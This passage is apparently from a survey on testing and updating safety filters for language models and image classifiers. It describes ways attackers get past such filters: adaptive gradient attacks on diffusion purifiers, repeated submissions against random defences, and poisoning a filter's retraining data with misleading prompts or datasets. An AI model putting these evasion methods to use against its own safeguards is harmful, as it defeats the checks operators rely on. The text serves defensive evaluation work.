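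The test set also had 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score an F1 of 0.985. The best model in the comparison, a small neural network called Mamba-130M, scored 0.981. Its accuracy and detection rate imply that it flagged roughly 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, which would make it unusable on real traffic.

In Fomin's data, detection of plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% when one dataset was left out of training to 44.6% when every dataset in the category was left out, because the filter could no longer train on HarmBench when tested on AdvBench, or the reverse. Detection of jailbreaks and prompt injections fell by a percentage point or less. On LLMail, detection rose by 9.9 points when the other prompt-injection datasets were also left out, so more examples of a category do not always help with a new source.

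These results suggest some caution about detectors that seem to generalise well. Fomin notes that TaskTracker, an earlier activation-based detector, was tested on attack types left out of training, but its training and test examples came from the same datasets. Liang and colleagues tested their detector on new jailbreaks, but the safe test prompts came from a different source than the jailbreaks. A useful check is to add harmless prompts in the same format as the attacks to the test set. If the false positive rate jumps, the detector was probably recognising the format.

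### Setting the threshold on real traffic

A defender who sets the threshold using a sample of harmless prompts gets the intended false positive rate only if real traffic resembles that sample.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on four detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four language models and twelve families of jailbreak. One detector was Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), which learns from harmless prompts and openly malicious requests. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a tidy collection of instructions, then ran it on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real users. The false positive rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. The small calibration sample did not explain the increase, because thresholds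 set on equally small samples of ToxicChat gave lower rates.

Setting the threshold on real prompts fixed the false positives but revealed how many attacks MTK missed. On Llama-2, the Dolly threshold caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across the families but flagged 23.6% of ToxicChat. The new threshold flagged 5.4% of ToxicChat and caught 57.0% of attacks. Reporting the 96.5% detection rate with the intended 5% false positive rate would be misleading, because neither threshold achieved both.

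The average also hid near-total failures. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of attacks that add a specially chosen suffix to the request, but it caught only 0.2% of them. Nearly all of them scored above most harmless prompts but below the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Small changes in traffic could therefore switch the filter between almost no protection and complete protection against this family.

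Although the highest average AUC was 0.962, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average when the false positive rate was capped at 1%, a more realistic limit for a chatbot. Fomin's probe also missed many attacks at low false positive rates. On left-out datasets, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks at a rate of 3% and 20.4% at 0.4%.

The choice of reference examples matters as well. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples built like SAA attacks and set the threshold again. The table gives average detection rates before and after these changes.

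| Model | SAA | Other eleven families |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

On three models, the new examples fixed the SAA problem but moderately worsened results on the other attack families. On Mistral, they worsened results on every family. A defender who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should therefore retest every family, including those the filter used to catch.

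Chance can also change a measured detection rate. When the test prompts stayed fixed and only the bank was redrawn at random, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Tehabsim and colleagues also ran the published code with 50 random seeds for each model. The developers' own seeds ranked first by average AUC on three models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds. Anyone who reports a detection rate from a single run should repeat the run with several seeds.

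### When almost every prompt is harmless

Test sets often contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, which makes a filter's alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are malicious, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flagged prompts that are malicious is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

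If a filter catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, then 99.9% of the prompts it flags on a balanced test set are malicious. If only one prompt in 10,000 is malicious, that share falls to about 9%, because among a million prompts the filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts.

| False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged per million | Share of flagged prompts that are malicious |
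|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 49% |

The table's constant 95% detection rate is optimistic, because a stricter threshold also lowers detection. Fomin's results show that this loss can be steep on unfamiliar data.

Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. If a filter flags none of 500 harmless prompts, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 6,000 of every million harmless prompts, and fewer than 2% of the prompts it flagged would be malicious.

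The acceptable rate of wrongly flagged prompts depends on what happens to a prompt after the filter flags it. A rate of 1,000 per million may be too high if the user gets a refusal. A much higher rate is acceptable if the prompt goes to a slower and more accurate classifier, as in Anthropic's 2026 system.

The defender then has to test the second classifier on the prompts that the first one flags. The harmless prompts in this group are the ones that look most like attacks, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic might flag 10% of them. If the first classifier flags 10,000 harmless prompts per million, the second would refuse 1,000 of them, not the 100 that the defender would have expected from a test on ordinary traffic.

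## Testing against attackers who adapt, and revising the training set

A filter or translator can do well on every attack left out of its training data and still fail against an attacker who studies it. In a held-out test, the researcher fixes the attacks in advance, often after preparing them against a different system. A real attacker can keep changing an input until it gets past the defence in use, so held-out tests tend to overestimate how well the defence works.

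Many of the translator tests described so far looked for a change $\delta$ that fools the classifier $f$ alone, and only then passed the image through the translator $T$. An adaptive attacker instead solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(T_r(x+\delta)),\, y)\big]$$

where $r$ is the random noise that the translator adds. This attacker wants a change that survives translation, whatever the noise happens to be. For language models, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Fomin considers such tests a complement to leaving out datasets.

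### Diffusion purification under better attacks

Diffusion purification is a useful case because several groups have attacked the same purifiers with steadily better methods. The attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, but a purifier may run its diffusion model dozens of times on one image, and storing every step takes too much memory. Researchers have used four ways around this:

- BPDA runs the purifier normally but calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned the image unchanged.
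- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, and numerical errors can spoil the answer.
- A surrogate process calculates the gradient through a few large denoising steps instead of many small ones.
- Checkpointing saves some intermediate results and recalculates the rest, which gives the exact gradient if the code is right.

BPDA suits simple purifiers such as blurring or JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that diffusion purifiers make much larger changes, even to clean images, so BPDA approximates them poorly.

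*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) showed how much a purifier's measured robustness depends on how the attacker computes gradients. The tests attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, averaging the gradient over 20 samples of the purifier's noise. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.4% when the attacker used the adjoint method and 46.8% with the surrogate process. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that keeps pulling its output back towards the incoming image, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1% with the surrogate process. The purifiers hadn't changed, so the higher scores were partly due to the attackers' poor gradients.

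The choice of attack also inflated the scores. In Lee and Kim's experiments, DiffPure scored 63.6% under AutoAttack, which many researchers treat as the standard test, although its usual version is not designed for defences that behave randomly. Under PGD, DiffPure scored 46.8% and an adversarially trained classifier scored 66.0%, but the classifier had the advantage of training on the kind of change used in the test. Lin and colleagues found that purifiers easily beat adversarially trained classifiers, but they used AutoAttack for two of their three threat models, so their comparison may overstate how well the purifiers work.

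A weak test can also lead a developer to choose the wrong design. Lee and Kim tried GDMP with different ways of pulling the output back towards the input:

| Measure used to pull the output back | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Difference in pixels | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

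A developer who tested only with BPDA would pick structural similarity, which has the best clean accuracy and almost the same robustness as the others. But it provides hardly any protection against the stronger attack. This makes sense, because a purifier that stays close to the incoming image also preserves more of the attack.

### Repeated attempts against a random defence

A purifier adds fresh noise each time, so the same attacked image may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If an image fools the system 20% of the time, a test that submits it once will probably record a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$). Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing a single purification understates this risk.

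The defender can respond by purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote. With nine independent purifications, the image above would fool the majority only about 2% of the time. But an adaptive attacker can look for an image that fools most purifications.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) tested both situations after finding errors in all the earlier checkpointing code they examined. Some programs averaged over too few noise samples, and some used slightly different time steps when calculating the gradient because of rounding. Others ignored one of the ways the input image affects the output. When Kassis and colleagues re-ran Wang and colleagues' attack with corrected gradients, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived all ten purifications fell from 22.7% to 10.2% for DiffPure and from 27.5% to 7.8% for GDMP. A majority vote raised robust accuracy to 38.3%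 and 25.4%, but the attacker still succeeded most of the time.

The correction mattered even more for MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The original evaluation reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but its gradients left out the guidance, which is the only way an attacker can influence the output. When the gradients included the guidance, robust accuracy was 25.8% by majority vote over 128 purifications. Only 2.7% of images were classified correctly after all 128 purifications, though that is a very strict test.

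Kassis and colleagues also tried an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which the purifier's noise does not hide as easily. It reduced robust accuracy to 3.1% or less for every combination of purifier and classifier they tested, even with majority voting. Robust accuracy was still only 0.8% when DiffPure was combined with an adversarially trained classifier. The attack limits how different the image may look according to LPIPS, instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Most purifiers were not tuned for that threat model, but a defender who worries about unforeseen attacks can't dismiss the result for that reason.

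Kassis and colleagues' explanation is that an attacker can steer the denoiser because it is itself a neural network. Nie and colleagues' proof that noise makes clean and attacked images more alike still holds, but it doesn't guarantee that the denoiser will then produce an image of the right object. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by giving the attacker the purifier's random choices. Without that uncertainty, the purifiers could do little to remove attacks. The study suggests adding attacked images to the diffusion model's training. Training on clean data was attractive because it didn't depend on particular attacks, and this change would give up some of that independence.

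Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0% under the smooth attack, while its own method was substantially more robust. But DiffPure and MimicDiffusion also looked strong in their developers' tests, so it would be sensible to wait for an independent attack on TARO.

### A checklist for adaptive tests

The history of purification suggests five things to do before trusting a robustness figure.

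1. Attack the whole system. For a translator, this means optimising through the translator and the protected model together, with exact gradients if memory allows. Lee and Kim recommend a surrogate process as the fallback. For a prompt filter, an attack should count as successful only if it gets past the filter and also obtains the forbidden answer.
2. Account for randomness. The attacker should average over many noise samples while building the attack, and the tester should submit the finished input many times. A report should give the success rate for one attempt and for several.
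3. Vary the attack budget, by changing the permitted size of a pixel change or the number of attempts allowed against a chatbot.
4. Report clean accuracy and false positives for the same version and threshold. Anthropic's prototype filter, for example, was robust partly because it refused so much ordinary traffic.
5. State which attacks informed training, including any that the developer used only to choose a threshold or the amount of noise, as DiffPure's developers did.

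On the third item, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend reporting a curve that gives robust accuracy at every size of change. A single point can mislead because two defences' curves may cross. One defence might keep 60% accuracy against small changes and 10% against larger ones, while another keeps 50% and 30%. In their tests on CIFAR-10, moving away from the standard $\ell_2$ limit shifted 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking. The curve also helps check the attack. An attack allowed larger changes can still make the smaller ones, so if its success rate falls as the limit rises, it is not working properly.

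These tests require a lot of computation. *ADBM* (2024) used exact gradients and many noise samples to measure DiffPure's robust accuracy at between 41% and 46%, and describes the computation required as high but worthwhile. Even such a test can only show that the attacks tried so far failed, and a better attack may appear later. The defender therefore also needs a way to change the defence after deployment.

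### Retraining from a few observed jailbreaks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a filter can learn a new jailbreak from very few examples. Its method, called jailbreak proliferation, gives one observed jailbreak to a language model, which summarises the jailbreak's strategy and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 of these prompts for each of six strategies and added ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a ready-made filter, on the mixture.

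Given one example of each strategy, the new filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on further attacks of the same kinds. The reduction was 93.6% on altered versions, which included attacks that encoded the request with a different code or hid it in a different writing task. A simpler defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on the original attacks, but its effectiveness fell much more on the altered ones.

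Generating more examples lowered the attacks' success rate. Averaged over original and altered attacks, it fell from about 12% when the researchers repeated the one observed example to 1.3% when they used all 1,000 attempts. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

There are three reasons to expect worse results in use. All the harmful requests came from AdvBench, where many requests are near-copies of others, so the training and test sets probably overlapped in content even though no request appeared in both. The harmless prompts for both training and testing came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues suggest that the filter's low refusal rate may be partly due to fitting to that dataset. Finally, the altered attacks came from the researchers, not from people trying to beat the updated filter.

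### Letting the filter label its own data

Rapid Response works only after someone has identified a successful jailbreak. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a filter could keep up with new jailbreaks without that help. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A filter trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

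In the self-labelling version, people label only the first month's prompts. Each week, the current filter labels the new prompts, and the researchers train a new filter on everything collected so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, the same as retraining with human labels for every prompt. The filter that was never retrained caught 95.8%.

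Self-labelling can reinforce the filter's mistakes, because if the filter labels a new jailbreak harmless, the next version is trained to treat similar prompts as harmless. Piet and colleagues found that self-labelling stopped helping when the first filter was weaker or the updates were less frequent. The table gives the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Set-up | No retraining | Filter's own labels | Human labels |
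|---|---|---|---|
| First month labelled, weekly updates | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| First week labelled, weekly updates | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| First week labelled, updates every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
| First month labelled, only the final layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

In the last three rows, self-labelling did worse than leaving the filter unchanged. Piet and colleagues ran these experiments only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the gap between self-labelling and human labels is much clearer. Retraining only on the prompts the filter was least sure about did not help either, and with half the data chosen this way, the filter caught 97.8%.

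The good result in the first row also depends on attacks changing slowly, and the dataset makes them appear to. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by randomly drawing from 76 templates and combining them with different harmful requests. The researchers chose the templates according to their popularity on a jailbreak-sharing website, so a popular one could appear for months. This may be realistic for users who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but it is a poor model of someone who invents a new attack. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't design prompts to evade the filter.

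They also tested the self-labelled filter on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset. Among prompts that produced harmful answers, the filter caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. A second system, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79% of them, respectively. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, this system separates the reusable part of the prompt from the request and tries that part with ten other harmful requests. It flags the prompt if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. Active monitoring is slower than the filter and made more mistakes on ordinary jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the filter automatically.

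### A production system with human confirmation

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that does much of this work for a commercial filter from the Chinese security company Sangfor. Each update has four steps:

1. Sangfor's security team confirms a new threat and supplies at least 30 examples. These may come from customers, internal tests, research papers or unusual clusters in the traffic.
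2. Language models generate about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless, and check the labels. For a newly forbidden topic, all the harmless examples are near-misses.
3. The system keeps every example that the current filter gets wrong or is unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones.
4. It trains a new filter from the base model on all the data kept so far. The new filter goes into use only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.

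The scores are F1 multiplied by 100. The next table follows six threats in the order in which the filter learned them.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before training on it | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
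| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the filter's score on a future threat by 3 to 11 points, while training on the threat itself raised it by 11 to 74. The filter therefore improved slightly on threats it had not seen, but far too little to make the next update unnecessary. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had slipped past the filter, so there was plenty of room to improve. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that were not used in training, though it had trained on attacks of the same kinds. On six general safety tests, its score fell very slightly on one and rose on the other five.

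In the gambling update, training only on examples that the old filter misclassified or classified with low confidence gave a false positive rate of 8.8%. Adding a sample of easy examples reduced it to 1.5%. A defender who retrains only on recent mistakes may therefore introduce new errors.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the old manual process. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. People had to take over for the other one, an attack in a language that had little training data and in which the models that generate examples were weak.

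### Noticing that an attack is new

The 16 hours begin when the security team starts confirming a threat, so they don't include the time it takes to notice one. This delay may matter more than the speed of training. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak 50 times a day, the operator notices it after six days, and an update takes one day. The attackers can use it 350 times. Cutting the update to a few hours would prevent fewer than 50 of those uses, while noticing the attack after two days would prevent 200.

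Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, try to detect new attack methods from the protected model's activations. They compare each attack prompt with a reference sample from every known method. For method $k$, with $n_k$ reference prompts, they calculate

$$p_k(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference prompts at least as unusual as } x}{n_k + 1}$$

If 4 of 99 reference prompts are at least as unusual as the new one, $p_k$ is 0.05. A low value is evidence that the prompt does not come from method $k$. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if the average stays high against every known method for three prompts in a row. A switch from one known attack to another should therefore rarely cause an alarm.

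This detector detected 46% of switches to an unknown method, and a version that accumulates evidence over the whole history detected 65%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 test sequences from a single known method. The methods that most resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. Across eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known attack was 0.98.

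Qian and colleagues then used the alarm to send all later prompts in a sequence for stricter review. In sequences that switched to an unknown method, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics blocked 39.7% of otherwise successful attacks without this step and between 47.1% and 49.7% with it. However, the test sequences contained only attacks, and each attacker stayed with one method for a while. In real traffic, another system would first have to separate suspected attacks from far more numerous harmless prompts, and it could miss the newest attacks.

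Some systems generate attacks to train on instead of waiting for real ones. *DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter on prompts from an automated attacker that also keeps improving, and reports that the filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe inputs across nine benchmarks. This can prepare the filter for attacks before anyone uses them, but only if the automated attacker generates them first. An operator would also need the false positive rate to judge whether the filter is usable.

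### Misleading examples

Retraining lets attackers influence what the filter learns. They could send many borderline prompts that the filter labels harmless, so that training on its own labels gradually moves its decision boundary. They could also send harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, to try to make the next version block ordinary users. Piet and colleagues saw no such problem in their main experiment, but nobody in their dataset was trying to cause it.

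The amount of human checking varies a lot between systems. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that searches for new public jailbreak datasets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and selects them partly by popularity, without human involvement. An attacker might publish a misleading dataset and inflate its popularity. *GRAD* (2026), a detector for attacks on AI agents, assumes that its labelled update data can be trusted. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update and say that this makes their system hard to poison. Human review seems likely to stop crude poisoning attempts, though a reviewer could still approve examples that teach the filter too broad a rule.

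Two precautions would take little effort. The operator can keep a set of human-labelled prompts out of training and reject any update that performs worse on them than the current filter. The operator can also store each round's data separately, so that a filter trained from scratch each time, like Sangfor's, can be retrained without a bad batch.

### When frequent updates are enough

Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when each failure does little damage. An operator can tolerate a few jailbreaks that produce insulting text and then block the rest, but if one answer could give someone the missing step in making a weapon, the update may come too late. The operator also has more time to notice an attack that needs a long series of answers rather than just one.

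Even for severe harms, there is a good case for frequent updates that take little compute. Anthropic's filters held until the last two days of their public demonstration, so updating them after any partly successful attacks earlier in the week might have stopped some later ones. Updates also make a jailbreak less valuable to share, since it may no longer work by the time others try it. A small filter is much easier to retrain than the model it protects, and Sangfor's results suggest it can be retrained in a day without losing earlier skills.

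An operator should therefore decide how often to update the filter based on the damage expected between an attack's first use and its removal, and should measure that whole period. For the most dangerous requests, the filter has to be strong before the first attempt, and a second safeguard, such as a check on the answer, should be in place in case the filter fails.
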